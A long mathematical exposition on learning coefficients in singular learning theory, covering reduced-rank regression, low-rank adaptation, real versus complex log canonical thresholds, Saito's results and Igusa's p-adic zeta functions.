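By the rule for sums, λ = r/2 + λ_R and m = m_R, where (λ_R, m_R) is the pair for R. Each regular direction adds 1/2 to λ, and only R still needs a resolution. If R is zero, λ = r/2 and m = 1.

### Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression is a network with linear hidden units and mean function BAx, where A is an H × N matrix and B is an M × H matrix. The true matrix B*A* has rank r*. If the second-moment matrix of the inputs is positive definite, K is comparable to the sum of the squared entries of BA − B*A*, and the entries of BA − B*A* generate the ideal.

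When M = N = H = 2 and B*A* = 0, there are eight parameters and the optimal set is BA = 0. This set splits into three smooth pieces according to the rank of A. If A = 0, B is free, so the dimension is 4. If A is invertible, B must be 0, so the dimension is again 4. If A has rank 1, it has three free parameters, and B must vanish on the image of A, which leaves B two free parameters. This last piece therefore has dimension 5, and the volume of a tube around it gives the bound λ ≤ (8 − 5)/2 = 3/2.

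Aoyagi and Watanabe proved in 2005 that this kind of bound is exact for reduced-rank regression. Their formula is

λ = ½ min [ r*(M + N − r*) + j(M − r*) + (N − r* − j)(H − r* − j) ],

where j runs from 0 to the smaller of N and H, minus r*. The first term counts the regular directions, j is the rank of A beyond r*, and the whole bracket is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the corresponding piece of W₀. The order m is 2 if two values of j reach the minimum, and otherwise 1.

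| Rank of the true 2 × 2 matrix | Bracket for j = 0, 1, 2 | (λ, m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 3, 4 | (3/2, 1) |
| 1 | 4, 4 | (2, 2) |
| 2 | 4 | (2, 1) |

Half the number of parameters would be 4 in every row.

We can check the second row by splitting. Let A and B be close to the matrix with 1 in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere. Three entries of BA change at first order, so they are regular directions. When these three entries equal their true values, the fourth entry equals b₂₂a₂₂ times a factor that is never zero. K is therefore comparable to three squares plus a₂₂²b₂₂², which gives (3/2 + 1/2, 2) = (2, 2).

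The formula also explains the model y = UVx from the previous section, with a 10 × 2 matrix U, a 2 × 3 matrix V and a true matrix of rank 1. The bracket is 14 for j = 0 and 21 for j = 1, and halving these gives the values 7 and 21/2 at the first two optimal points there. When the hidden layer is wide enough that H + r* ≥ M + N, λ is MN/2 regardless of H, because BA has only MN entries.

### Low-rank adaptation

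Low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune large neural networks, freezes a trained weight matrix and learns only a low-rank correction BA. In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) computed how the rest of the network affects λ for such a correction. They adapted one layer of a single-output network and replaced the network with its first-order approximation around the trained weights.

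Let h(x) be the vector of activations that enter the layer, and let g(x) contain the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. The correction then changes the network's output by g(x)ᵀBA h(x). With noise of variance 1,

K = ½ E[ (g(x)ᵀ(BA − B*A*)h(x))² ].

This is a quadratic form in the entries of BA − B*A*. If it is positive definite, K is comparable to the sum of the squared entries, and λ is the same as in reduced-rank regression. Since BA − B*A* has rank at most H + r*, λ is also the same under the weaker condition that no nonzero matrix S of rank at most H + r* makes g(x)ᵀS h(x) zero for almost every input x.

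If there are such matrices, only the visible combinations of entries generate the ideal, and λ can be lower. In an example by Ferry and colleagues, B is a column (b₁, b₂), A is a row (a₁, a₂), and the true matrix has a 1 in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere. Put u = a₁b₁ − 1. Near a₁ = b₁ = 1, the pair depends on which entries affect the output:

| Entries without effect on the output | K is comparable to | (λ, m) |
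|---|---|---|
| None | u² + a₂² + b₂² | (3/2, 1) |
| Upper right | u² + b₂² | (1, 1) |
| Upper right and lower left | u² + a₂²b₂² | (1, 2) |

All three models have the same four parameters and the same true matrix. They differ only in the frozen part of the network.

Invisible matrices also add new points to the optimal set, and the minimum may occur at one of them. In a second example, with 3 × 3 matrices, H = 2 and r* = 1, the local pair at the true parameter is (3, 2). Adding invisible matrices to the true matrix gives other matrices with the same outputs, including one of rank 2 where K is comparable to five squares plus the square of a product of three coordinates. The pair there is the global pair, (3, 3). Only m differs, so the new point changes the log log n term of the free energy but not the log n term.

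Ferry and colleagues also estimated λ for RoBERTa, a language model with 12 attention layers, by sampling from the posterior under the first-order approximation. They adapted one 768 × 768 matrix at a time with H = 8. The reduced-rank formula with r* = 8 gives λ = 6,112, but all their estimates were below 256. The data explain part of this gap, because the outputs on 512 training examples can depend on at most 512 combinations of entries. In a separate test on images of rotated digits, the error of the first-order approximation grew during training until it was as large as the change in the output. The theory is therefore more accurate near the trained weights than at the end of fine-tuning.

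### An exact algorithm for two parameters

After K is replaced by a polynomial, that polynomial still has to be resolved. For two parameters, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids a full resolution. The algorithm takes a polynomial in x and y with rational coefficients that is comparable to K, and returns the exact λ at the origin but not m.

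To construct the Newton polygon, the algorithm plots a point (i, j) for every monomial xⁱyʲ in the polynomial, adds the quadrant above and to the right of each point, and takes the convex hull. The diagonal i = j enters this region at a point (δ, δ). In good coordinates λ = 1/δ, but not in bad ones.

For example, let f = (x + y)² + 2x⁴ + y⁴. The lower edge of the polygon runs from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so δ = 1, which suggests λ = 1. To test the coordinates, keep only the terms on an edge and set x = 1. The result here is (1 + y)², whose root −1 has multiplicity 2. Since 2 is greater than δ, the coordinates are bad. The algorithm then substitutes y − x for y, which gives

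y² + 2x⁴ + (y − x)⁴.

The edge now runs from (4, 0) to (0, 2), so δ = 4/3. No root has a multiplicity above 4/3, so λ = 1/δ = 3/4. Keeping only the lowest-degree part of f, (x + y)², would also have given the wrong value, λ = 1/2. Lin gives the same warning for (x + y)² + y⁴.

Alexander Varchenko introduced this method in 1976. Its substitutions may never end. For ((1 + x)y − x)², they remove x, −x², x³ and so on from the series of x/(1 + x), and a double root remains each time. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x substitutions are enough to find λ, where d_x and d_y are the degrees of the polynomial in x and y. If the coordinates are still bad after that many, λ is 1 divided by the multiplicity of the root that causes this. In the example, this correctly gives 1/2, because (1 + x)y − x can serve as a coordinate.

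They applied the algorithm to networks that use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer and raise each hidden unit's input to the k-th power. The matrix has the entries x + y, x², x² and y², and the true mean is 0. With one layer, the sum of squared coefficients is the polynomial f above. For k = 2 and one to five layers, λ is 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. All twelve values they computed, for k from 2 to 4, equal 3/4 divided by 1 + k + … + k^(L−1), where L is the number of layers. This divisor is the degree of the output in the matrix entries, so λ falls quickly as layers are added.

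For five layers and k = 2, expanding the polynomial took 154 seconds, and the algorithm then took 66 seconds. Some larger cases did not finish within an hour. Computing the global λ also requires the local values at the polynomial's other singular zeros, and the algorithm does not yet handle zeros with irrational coordinates. For more than two parameters, the authors know of no algorithm that avoids resolution of singularities.

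### Where the reduction fails

The sum of squares for discrete models relied on positive true probabilities. If some qᵢ are zero, the same calculation gives

K = Σ qᵢ(tᵢ − 1 − log tᵢ) + Σ pᵢ,

where the first sum runs over the outcomes with qᵢ > 0 and the second over those with qᵢ = 0. The impossible outcomes enter through pᵢ instead of pᵢ². Suppose a coin never lands heads, and the model gives heads the probability w². Then K = −log(1 − w²), which behaves like w², so λ = 1/2. The sum of squared differences is 2w⁴, which would give λ = 1/4. The comparison rule still works here if we compare K with the corrected sum. This is why the Turing-machine model needed a small fixed chance of a random output.

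For continuous data, K may be infinite near the optimum. If the model is the uniform distribution on [0, w] and the true distribution has w = 1, then K = log w for w ≥ 1 and is infinite for w < 1. Restricted to w ≥ 1, this model has λ = 1, twice the value of 1/2 for a regular one-parameter model.

A truth outside the model causes a different failure. Suppose the model gives heads the probability 1/2 + w², while the true probability is 1/4. The best parameter is w = 0, and

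K = −¼ log(1 + 2w²) − ¾ log(1 − 2w²),

which behaves like w². The squared difference between the model at w and the model at 0 behaves like w⁴. So λ is 1/2, not the 1/4 that the ideal would suggest. In regression, expanding the square around the best parameter produces a similar extra term, the product of the change in the mean function and the error that remains at the optimum. This term can be larger than the squared change.

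With a truth outside the model, K may not be comparable to any sum of squares of analytic functions. In the last example, replace w² by Theodore Motzkin's polynomial

M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + z⁶ − 3x²y²z²,

with the parameters x, y and z close to 0. M is never negative, because the average of its first three terms is at least x²y²z², and K is comparable to M. Suppose M were comparable to f₁² + … + f_k². Each fᵢ² would be at most a constant times M, so fᵢ could have no terms of degree below 3, and the square of its cubic part g would also be at most a constant times M. For x = 0 or y = 0, M equals z⁶, so g could contain only z³, x²y, xy² and xyz. But g would also have to vanish at the four points (±1, ±1, 1), where M is zero, and this forces all four coefficients to be 0. The sum of squares would then have no terms of degree below 8, too small near the origin to be comparable to M, which has degree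 6. K still has a learning coefficient, but we have to resolve K itself to find it. Blowing up the origin gives the ratio 3/6, and λ = 1/2.

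## How does the real log canonical threshold differ from the complex one?

Algebraic geometers usually work over the complex numbers, so most of their results on thresholds concern the complex log canonical threshold. Its definition is close to that of λ, and their formulas can sometimes be used directly in statistics. But the complex threshold also depends on zeros at complex parameter values, which don't affect learning. Suppose a normal distribution with variance 1 has mean x² + y² + z² and the true mean is 0. Then λ = 3/4, but if the mean is x² + y² − z² instead, λ = 1/2. Replacing z with iz turns one mean into the other, so the complex threshold is the same for both models.

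### Three definitions of the complex threshold

Let f be an analytic function of d complex variables that vanishes at a point P but not identically near it. The complex threshold of f at P, familiar from the b-function, is the least upper bound of the numbers c for which |f|^(−2c) has a finite integral near P.

A resolution of singularities turns this into a formula. On the resolved space, f vanishes along finitely many hypersurfaces, which geometers call divisors. For the cusp y² = x³, these were the three lines that the blow-ups created and the curve itself. As before, f and the Jacobian vanish along the j-th divisor to orders N_j and h_j. In complex variables, volumes scale by the square of the Jacobian's absolute value, so near u_j = 0 the integrand behaves like |u_j| to the power 2h_j − 2cN_j. In polar coordinates, its integral over a small disc is finite exactly when 2h_j − 2cN_j +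 1 > −1, that is, when c < (h_j + 1)/N_j. The threshold is therefore

c = min (h_j + 1)/N_j,

with the minimum over all divisors that have a point above P. This has the same form as the real formula because the exponents and the dimension both double.

The third definition, from which Kollár starts, also works when the space itself is singular. It uses the number cN_j − h_j for each divisor. The pair consisting of the space and c times the hypersurface f = 0 is log canonical if each of these numbers is at most 1, and the threshold is the largest c for which this holds. When one of the numbers equals 1, the volume form divided by f^c has a pole like du/u, whose integral is a logarithm, which is why the name includes "log". "Canonical" refers to the canonical divisor, which records the zeros and poles of a volume form.

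For a sum of powers, x₁^(b₁) + … + x_d^(b_d), Kollár gives

c = min(1, 1/b₁ + … + 1/b_d).

The cusp has c = 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The bound of 1 comes from the smooth points of f = 0, where N = 1 and h = 0.

Birational geometers study properties of algebraic varieties (the solution sets of polynomial equations) that do not change under modifications such as blow-ups. Their minimal model program simplifies a variety in steps. Some of these steps, called flips, cut out a small subset and replace it with another. Vyacheslav Shokurov used thresholds in his 1992 proof that log flips, a class of these steps, exist in dimension three. He also conjectured that the thresholds in a given dimension never form an infinite increasing sequence. For example, the largest threshold below 1 is 5/6 in dimension two and 41/42 in dimension three. Christopher Hacon, James McKernan and Chenyang Xu proved the conjecture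 in 2014. Conjectures of this kind help to show that a sequence of flips must end. Related invariants give criteria for certain varieties to have Kähler–Einstein metrics, a special kind of curved geometry.

### Divisors with real points

If f has real coefficients, we can resolve it by blow-ups defined by real equations. Jaudon (2026) explains in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* that this resolution gives both thresholds. The complex threshold is the minimum of (h_j + 1)/N_j over all the divisors, while the real threshold is the minimum over only those that contain a real point above P. The real threshold is at least as large as the complex one because its minimum is over a subset of the same divisors.

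For the cusp, all four divisors have real points, and both thresholds are 5/6. (The cusp model had λ = 5/12 because its K is half the square of y² − x³, which halves the threshold.)

For x² + y² + z², blow up the origin by setting x = u, y = uv and z = uw. Then

f = u²(1 + v² + w²),

with Jacobian u². The divisor u = 0 has N = 2 and h = 2, so its ratio is 3/2. The other divisor, 1 + v² + w² = 0, has ratio 1 but no real points. The real threshold is therefore 3/2 and the complex threshold is 1. The table adds the order of the pole for the real and the complex integral.

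| f | Ratios of divisors with real points | Ratios of the others | Real threshold (order) | Complex threshold (order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y² − x³ | 1, 1, 5/6, 1 | none | 5/6 (1) | 5/6 (1) |
| x² + y² − z² | 3/2, 1 | none | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| x² + y² + z² | 3/2 | 1 | 3/2 (1) | 1 (1) |
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 1 (1) | 1 (2) |

In the last row, the real and complex thresholds are equal, but the orders differ. The divisors u = 0 and 1 + v² = 0 both have ratio 1 and meet at v = ±i, which raises the order of the complex pole to 2.

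In *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds*, Kosta and Windisch (2024) show that the real and complex thresholds are equal if every divisor has a real point. The orders are also equal if, whenever some divisors meet at a complex point, there is a real point that lies on exactly the same divisors. The function y(y − x² − 1) satisfies only the first condition. The curves y = 0 and y = x² + 1 both have real points, but they cross only at x = ±i, so the complex pole has order 2 and the real pole has order 1.

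Kosta and Windisch also had to prove that a complex resolution gives real normal crossing form at its real points. Their proof assumes that real equations define each divisor separately. The claim is false without this assumption, since x² + y² = (x + iy)(x − iy) is already a monomial in complex coordinates but not in real ones.

Both conditions hold when f is a product of real linear forms, possibly with repeated factors. The zero set of f is then a union of hyperplanes through the origin, and f has a resolution that blows up only intersections of these hyperplanes, all of which are real. Each intersection, including the hyperplanes themselves, gives a ratio: its codimension divided by the number of factors of f that vanish on it. The threshold is the smallest of these ratios, and the order is the largest number of subspaces in a nested chain whose members all attain it.

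For example, let a normal distribution have mean x²y(x + y) and let the true mean be 0. Then K is ½x⁴y²(x + y)². The origin has codimension 2 and all eight linear factors vanish there, so its ratio is 2/8. The ratio is 1/4 on the line x = 0 and 1/2 on the other two lines. The origin and the line x = 0 both attain the minimum, and the origin lies on that line, so (λ, m) = (1/4, 2).

Jaudon proves that with only two variables, the real and complex thresholds at a real point are always equal. If a branch of the curve f = 0 through that point is not real and f vanishes to order M on it, then f also vanishes to order M on the complex conjugate branch. So f vanishes to order at least 2M at the point, and blowing up the point gives a divisor with real points whose ratio is at most 2/(2M) = 1/M, the ratio of the branch. A similar count covers the divisors that a resolution creates at pairs of non-real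 points.

For two-parameter models, we can therefore use formulas from the complex case for λ, but not for m. Kollár quotes one such formula, due to Jun-ichi Igusa, for a curve f = 0 with a single branch. The branch is parametrized by x = t^k and y = a series in t, where k is the order of f at the origin. If n is the first exponent in the series for y that k does not divide, the complex threshold is 1/k + 1/n. Conversely, the algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, which computes λ exactly for two parameters, also gives the complex threshold of its input.

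### Why statistics needs the real threshold

For a regular model with d parameters, K is a sum of d squares in suitable coordinates. By Kollár's formula, the complex threshold of K is 1 for every d ≥ 2, while the real threshold λ is d/2. With ten parameters and n = 10,000, the penalty λ log n is 46, but replacing λ with the complex threshold would give 9.2.

The complex threshold of K never exceeds 1, so for any model with λ > 1 it is only a lower bound on λ. The bound can still be useful. If K vanishes to order p at a point, its complex threshold there is at least 1/p, so λ there is also at least 1/p.

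For a regular model we can close the gap by using an ideal instead of K. The complex threshold of an ideal with generators f₁, …, f_k comes from the integral of

(|f₁|² + … + |f_k|²)^(−c).

For the generators w₁, …, w_d, the sum is the squared distance from the origin in 2d real dimensions, and the integral is finite for c < d. The real threshold of this ideal is also d, and by Lin's theorem λ is half of it. The absolute values matter because |w₁|² + … + |w_d|² is zero only at the origin, while the polynomial w₁² + … + w_d² is also zero at complex points such as (1, i, 0, …, 0).

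This does not work for every model, because the generators may share non-real zeros. If the mean is x² + y² + z², the ideal has that single generator, with real threshold 3/2 and complex threshold 1. The true λ is 3/4, half the real threshold, while half the complex threshold is 1/2. Jaudon notes that the powers (x² + y² + z²)^k have real threshold 3/(2k) and complex threshold 1/k, so there can be a gap even when the real threshold is below 1.

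Over the real numbers, (x² + y² + z²)² lies between x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ and three times that sum, so by the comparison rule we can replace the generator x² + y² + z² with the three generators x², y² and z². These vanish together only at the origin, even over the complex numbers, and the complex threshold of their ideal is 3/2. The comparison rule preserves the real threshold but not the complex one, because its inequalities need to hold only at real parameters.

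### Saito's answers to Watanabe

Saito wrote his 2007 note to answer several questions about real thresholds that Watanabe's work on learning had raised. He showed that −λ is always a root of the b-function, but it is not the largest root when the real and complex thresholds differ, because the largest root is minus the complex threshold. His proof also shows that the order m of the pole at −λ is at most the multiplicity of −λ as a root. Integration by parts gives b(z) ζ(z) = ∫ K^(z+1) φ₁ dw, where φ₁ is a smooth weight. The right-hand side is finite at z = −λ, so b(z) must cancel the whole pole of ζ there.

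Saito also compared the real and complex jumping numbers, which generalize the thresholds. The real jumping numbers of f are the values of α at which the integral of |g|/|f|^α near the point stops being finite, for different analytic functions g. The smallest is the real threshold, given by g = 1. In statistical terms, the real jumping numbers are the learning coefficients at that point for priors that behave like |g|. Complex jumping numbers are defined in the same way, using the integral of |g|²/|f|^(2α) over complex space.

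His example shows that a real threshold need not appear anywhere among the complex jumping numbers. One function of the kind he describes is

f = (x² + y² + z²)² + x⁶ + 2y⁶ + 3z⁶.

Up to a factor of ½, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a four-dimensional normal model with mean (x² + y² + z², x³, √2 y³, √3 z³) and a true normal distribution with mean 0, both with identity covariance.

Blowing up the origin as before gives

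f = u⁴(Q² + u²H), with Q = 1 + v² + w² and H = 1 + 2v⁶ + 3w⁶.

At real points Q is at least 1, so this is already in normal crossing form. The only divisor with real points, E₁, has N = 4 and h = 2, so the learning coefficient is λ = 3/4. If g vanishes to order k at the origin, the integral of |g|/f^α is finite for α < (3 + k)/4. The real jumping numbers are therefore 3/4, 1, 5/4, 3/2 and so on.

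Over the complex numbers, we also have to blow up the curve u = Q = 0. Along this curve, u⁴ has order 4 and Q² + u²H has order 2, so the new divisor E₂ has N = 6. Its Jacobian order is h = 3, one more than for E₁. The ratio (h + 1)/N is 4/6, which gives a complex threshold of 2/3, compared with 3/4 over the reals. The gap remains if we use the ideal of the four means. Its real and complex thresholds are 3/2 and 4/3, and halving them gives 3/4 and 2/3 again.

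We can check directly that 3/4 is not a complex jumping number. For the complex integral to be finite at α, g must vanish to an order greater than 4α − 3 on E₁ and greater than 6α − 4 on E₂. At α = 2/3, the second condition first requires g to vanish on E₂, which lies above the origin, so g must be zero at the origin. At α = 3/4, the first condition first requires g to vanish on E₁, but E₁ also lies above the origin, so any g that is zero at the origin already satisfies it. Nothing changes at 3/4, and the next complex jumping number is 5/6. Saito excluded 3/4 using Hodge theory instead. The complex jumping numbers are 2/3, 5/6, 1 and the sums of these with positive whole numbers, so they share only whole numbers with the real ones.

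Every complex jumping number less than one unit above the complex threshold gives a root of the b-function. In this example, the real integral accounts for the root −3/4, but the complex jumping numbers do not.

Saito's note states a more general theorem, that every real jumping number below λ + 1 gives a root, but this fails for x² + y² + z². For this polynomial, g = x gives the jumping number 2, which is less than λ + 1 = 5/2, but the only roots are −1 and −3/2. The proof assumes that the integral of g·f^s grows without bound as s approaches minus the jumping number. This is true if g never changes sign, as for g = 1, but for g = x the positive and negative parts cancel.

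### Counting curves instead of resolving singularities

We can also find both thresholds by counting conditions on curves. Consider a curve through parameter space whose coordinates are polynomials in t of degree at most n. It has (n + 1)d coefficients. Let 𝒳ₙ be the set of those curves along which f vanishes to order exactly n at t = 0, and let its codimension be the number of independent conditions that this places on the coefficients. Jaudon proves that the real threshold is the smallest value of

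(codimension of the real part of 𝒳ₙ)/n

over all n ≥ 1. Mircea Mustață had earlier proved the corresponding formula for the complex threshold, with complex coefficients.

For f = x² + y² + z² and curves with real coefficients, the squares cannot cancel, so f vanishes to order 2k only if x, y and z each vanish to order at least k. The first k coefficients of each must then be zero, which gives 3k conditions for order 2k, a ratio of 3/2. With complex coefficients, the curve can start at a nonzero point of the cone x² + y² + z² = 0. Making the first n coefficients of f vanish then takes only n conditions, so the ratio is 1. For the cusp, the curves with the smallest ratio have x of order 2 and y of order 3 in both the real and the complex case, which gives five conditions for order 6 and a ratio of 5/6.

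In *A remarkable subset of poles of the motivic zeta function*, Budur, de Lorenzo Poza and colleagues (2026) derive further limits from the same ratios. Let N be a common multiple of the orders N_j. Among the n that leave a fixed remainder on division by N, the ratio converges as n grows, provided any of these sets 𝒳ₙ are nonempty. For x²(x − 1)³, the limits are 1/2 and 1/3, depending on the remainder. The smallest limit is always the complex threshold. Budur and colleagues prove that the negative of each limit is a pole of the motivic zeta function, a series whose coefficients record the sets 𝒳ₙ themselves, not only their dimensions. They also prove that, for real f, the negative of the real threshold is always a pole of the corresponding series.

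### Thresholds with signs

A real function can be positive on one side of its zero set and negative on the other, and it may behave differently on the two sides. Jaudon defines a threshold for each sign by integrating |f|^(−s) only over the points where f ≥ 0 or only over those where f ≤ 0. The ordinary real threshold is the smaller of the two. Since K is never negative, only its positive threshold matters in learning theory.

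One of Jaudon's examples is

f = y⁸ + x⁴y² + x⁷.

Its positive threshold is 5/16. Near the origin, f is negative only when x < 0 and |y| is less than about |x|^(3/2). There, f is comparable to −|x|⁷ away from the edges of the region, so the integral of |f|^(−s) behaves like the integral of |x|^(−7s+3/2). This is finite for s < 5/14, so the negative threshold is 5/14. A real threshold is at most d/p, where p is the order to which f vanishes. Here d/p = 2/6, which is less than 5/14, so the bound does not hold for each sign separately.

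### Two properties that fail over the real numbers

Complex thresholds are lower semicontinuous. If a family of functions f_t depends algebraically on t, the threshold of f₀ at a given point is at most that of f_t for all t close to 0.

Kollár uses this property to prove the lower bound 1/p. If f vanishes to order p at the origin, choose coordinates in which it contains the term x₁^p with coefficient 1, and consider

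f_t = t^(−p) f(tx₁, t²x₂, …, t²x_d).

For t ≠ 0, f_t is f in rescaled coordinates, so it has the same threshold. As t goes to 0, f_t converges to x₁^p, whose threshold is 1/p. By semicontinuity, the threshold of f is at least 1/p.

Real thresholds do not have this property. In one of Jaudon's examples,

f_t = x² + y² + z² + tz.

At t = 0 its real threshold at the origin is 3/2. For any other t, the derivative in z is not zero at the origin, so f_t can serve as a coordinate and the threshold is 1. The complex threshold is 1 for all t. (Another of his examples, x² + y² + tz², does satisfy the inequality, because its real threshold is 1 for t ≤ 0 and 3/2 for t > 0.)

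If f_t is the mean of a normal distribution and the true mean is 0, λ at the origin is 3/4 for t = 0 and 1/2 otherwise. The optimal set is a single point at t = 0, but for t ≠ 0 it is a sphere of radius |t|/2 that passes through the origin. An arbitrarily small change in the model can therefore lower λ by a fixed amount, which lower semicontinuity would rule out.

The other property is a form of inversion of adjunction, which compares a function f with its restriction to a smooth hypersurface H. Over the complex numbers, the threshold of f at a point of H is at least that of the restriction. Geometers use this to reduce a problem in d dimensions to one in d − 1, since a lower bound for the restriction is also a lower bound for f.

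Jaudon's counterexample over the real numbers is

f = x² + y² + z² + w³,

with H given by w = 0. The restriction has real threshold 3/2, but f itself has real threshold 1 at the origin. With f as the mean of a normal distribution and a true mean of 0, fixing w = 0 gives λ = 3/4, while leaving w free gives λ = 1/2. The model with an extra parameter thus has the smaller learning coefficient. When w is fixed at 0, the origin is the only optimal parameter, but when w is free, every choice of x, y and z near 0 has a real w that makes the mean zero.

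## What do Igusa's p-adic zeta functions have in common with the zeta function of learning?

The real and complex thresholds come from the same kind of integral, taken over the real numbers and the complex numbers respectively. Igusa studied this kind of integral over the p-adic numbers, where it encodes the number of solutions of polynomial equations modulo powers of a prime p. The poles of his zeta function determine how fast these numbers grow, much as the poles of ζ determine the near-optimal volume.

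### The p-adic integers

For a prime p, a p-adic integer is an infinite expansion a₀ + a₁p + a₂p² + …, where each digit is a whole number from 0 to p − 1. We add and multiply these expansions as in ordinary base-p arithmetic, starting from the lowest digit. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … are the expansions with finitely many nonzero digits. For p = 3, the expansion 2 + 2·3 + 2·9 + … represents −1, because adding 1 turns every digit into 0 and carries 1 to the next.

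The p-adic absolute value |x|ₚ is p^(−k), where p^k is the highest power of p that divides x, and |0|ₚ = 0, so a number is small if a high power of p divides it. With p = 3, |5|₃ = 1, |18|₃ = 1/9 and |162|₃ = 1/81. The distance between 1 and 82 is only 1/81, while the distance between 1 and 2 is 1.

We define a measure on the p-adic integers by choosing every digit independently and uniformly at random. Then p^k divides x exactly when the first k digits of x are 0, which has probability p^(−k). The whole set has measure 1, and this measure will serve as a uniform prior. For d variables, we choose d such numbers independently.

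### Counting solutions

Let f be a polynomial in d variables with integer coefficients. Igusa's zeta function is

Zₚ(s) = ∫ |f(x)|ₚ^s dx,

with the integral over all d-tuples of p-adic integers. It converges for Re s > 0, because |f|ₚ is never more than 1.

Let Sₖ be the number of solutions of f = 0 modulo p^k. The condition |f(x)|ₚ ≤ p^(−k) means that p^k divides f(x), which depends only on the first k digits of each coordinate of x. The set of such x therefore has measure Sₖ/p^(dk). This measure is the p-adic version of the near-optimal volume V(t) at t = p^(−k), so counting solutions modulo p^k is equivalent to measuring this volume.

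We can also compute Zₚ shell by shell, as we did for ζ. On the shell where |f|ₚ = p^(−k), the integrand is p^(−ks), so with S₀ = 1

Zₚ(s) = Σ p^(−ks) ( Sₖ/p^(dk) − Sₖ₊₁/p^(d(k+1)) ), k = 0, 1, 2, …

If we write T = p^(−s) and P(T) = Σ (Sₖ/p^(dk)) T^k, this becomes the identity that Veys gives,

Zₚ(s) = (1 + (T − 1) P(T))/T.

The zeta function and the list of solution counts thus determine each other.

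For f = x², the absolute value is p^(−2k) when p^k is the highest power that divides x, which happens with probability p^(−k)(1 − 1/p). Summing the geometric series gives

Zₚ(s) = (1 − 1/p)/(1 − p^(−1−2s)).

The denominator is zero when p^(−1−2s) = 1, so the poles are −1/2 + πij/log p for every integer j. They all have real part −1/2, the same value as the largest pole of the real integral of (x²)^z.

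We can also count the solutions directly. Since p^k divides x² exactly when p^⌈k/2⌉ divides x, there are p^⌊k/2⌋ solutions modulo p^k, which is a fraction p^(−⌈k/2⌉) of all residues. Modulo 27, for example, the solutions are 0, 9 and 18. The real volume on [0, 1] is V(t) = √t. At t = p^(−k), it equals the p-adic volume when k is even and is larger by a factor of √p when k is odd.

The ratio of the p-adic volume to √t therefore keeps oscillating, because of the poles with nonzero imaginary part. The earlier example of an oscillating volume, where K took only the values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, was also p-adic, because that K has the same distribution as half the 2-adic absolute value of a random 2-adic integer.

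### Igusa's rationality theorem

Zenon Borevich and Igor Shafarevich conjectured that P(T) is always a ratio of two polynomials in T, so that from some k on, a linear recurrence gives each count Sₖ from a fixed number of earlier counts. Igusa proved the conjecture by showing that Zₚ(s) is a rational function of p^(−s). Jan Denef later found a different proof using model theory, a branch of logic (Nguyen and Yasuda, 2026, *On Igusa's conjectures for weighted homogeneous polynomials with isolated singularities*).

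Igusa's proof follows the resolution argument for the real integral. Hironaka's theorem also holds over the p-adic numbers, so we can cover the region with charts in which f is a monomial times a factor a(u) that is never zero. As before, N_j and h_j are the orders to which f and the Jacobian vanish along the j-th divisor.

The rest is simpler than in the real case. Two p-adic balls either are disjoint or one contains the other, so we can choose disjoint charts and need no partition of unity. Moreover, if y is closer to x than x is to 0, then |y|ₚ = |x|ₚ. The absolute value of a(u) is therefore constant on small enough balls, and we can take it out of the integral. For each coordinate, this leaves at most an integral of the form

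∫ |u|ₚ^(Ns+h) du = (1 − 1/p) p^(−e(Ns+h+1)) / (1 − p^(−(Ns+h+1))),

where u runs over the multiples of p^e. The zeta function is a finite sum of products of such expressions, and its poles lie among the numbers

−(h_j + 1)/N_j + 2πik/(N_j log p), with k any whole number.

The candidate poles of the real integral have the same starting values −(h_j + 1)/N_j, but they continue to the left in steps of 1/N_j because of the Taylor coefficients of the weight. In the p-adic integral, the weight is locally constant, so only the first term of its Taylor series remains. The p-adic candidates instead repeat in the imaginary direction, because the nonzero values of |u|ₚ are all powers of p.

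The cusp f = y² − x³ shows how a pole arises without computing a resolution. Put x = p²X and y = p³Y. Then f = p⁶(Y² − X³), and the substitution shrinks measures by a factor of p⁵. The part of the integral where p² divides x and p³ divides y is therefore p^(−5−6s) Zₚ(s). Moving it to the left-hand side gives Zₚ the denominator 1 − p^(−5−6s), whose zeros have real part −5/6. The remaining part of the integral is elementary, and the result for every prime p is

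Zₚ(s) = (1 − p⁻¹)(1 − p⁻²T + p⁻²T² − p⁻⁵T⁵) / ((1 − p⁻¹T)(1 − p⁻⁵T⁶)), where T = p^(−s).

This is the p-adic form of the earlier calculation with x = r² cos θ and y = r³ sin θ. The same substitution gives the recurrence

Sₖ = (p − 1)p^(k−1) + p⁷ Sₖ₋₆ for k ≥ 6.

The first term counts the solutions where p does not divide both coordinates, and the second counts those near the cusp. With p = 2 and k = 6, there are 32 + 128 = 160 solutions modulo 64, while the line y = 0 has 64. Solving the recurrence for k = 6j and dividing by the number of pairs gives the fraction

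(1 + 1/p) p^(−5j) − p^(−6j−1).

With t = p^(−6j), the two terms are multiples of t^(5/6) and t. The area of the region in the real unit disc where |y² − x³| < t has the same exponents in the first two terms of its expansion for small t.

### How far the analogy goes

As in the real case, the integrand is never negative, so the largest candidate pole cannot cancel if we use only divisors with p-adic points above the region of integration. If the largest real part of a pole is −λₚ and the highest order of a pole with that real part is m, the fraction Sₖ/p^(dk) shrinks like p^(−λₚk) k^(m−1), up to a factor bounded between two positive constants. The factor k^(m−1) corresponds to the power of log(1/t) in the real volume, since log(1/t) = k log p.

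Unlike λ, however, λₚ and m can depend on the prime. Take f = x² + y². If p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, there is a p-adic square root of −1, so f factors into two independent coordinates u and v, and the poles have order 2. If the remainder is 3, then p divides x² + y² only when it divides both x and y. In that case

Zₚ(s) = (1 − p⁻²)/(1 − p^(−2−2s)),

and the poles have order 1. There are nine solutions modulo 5 but only one modulo 7. So for p = 7 the polynomial behaves as it does over the real numbers, and for p = 5 as it does over the complex numbers.

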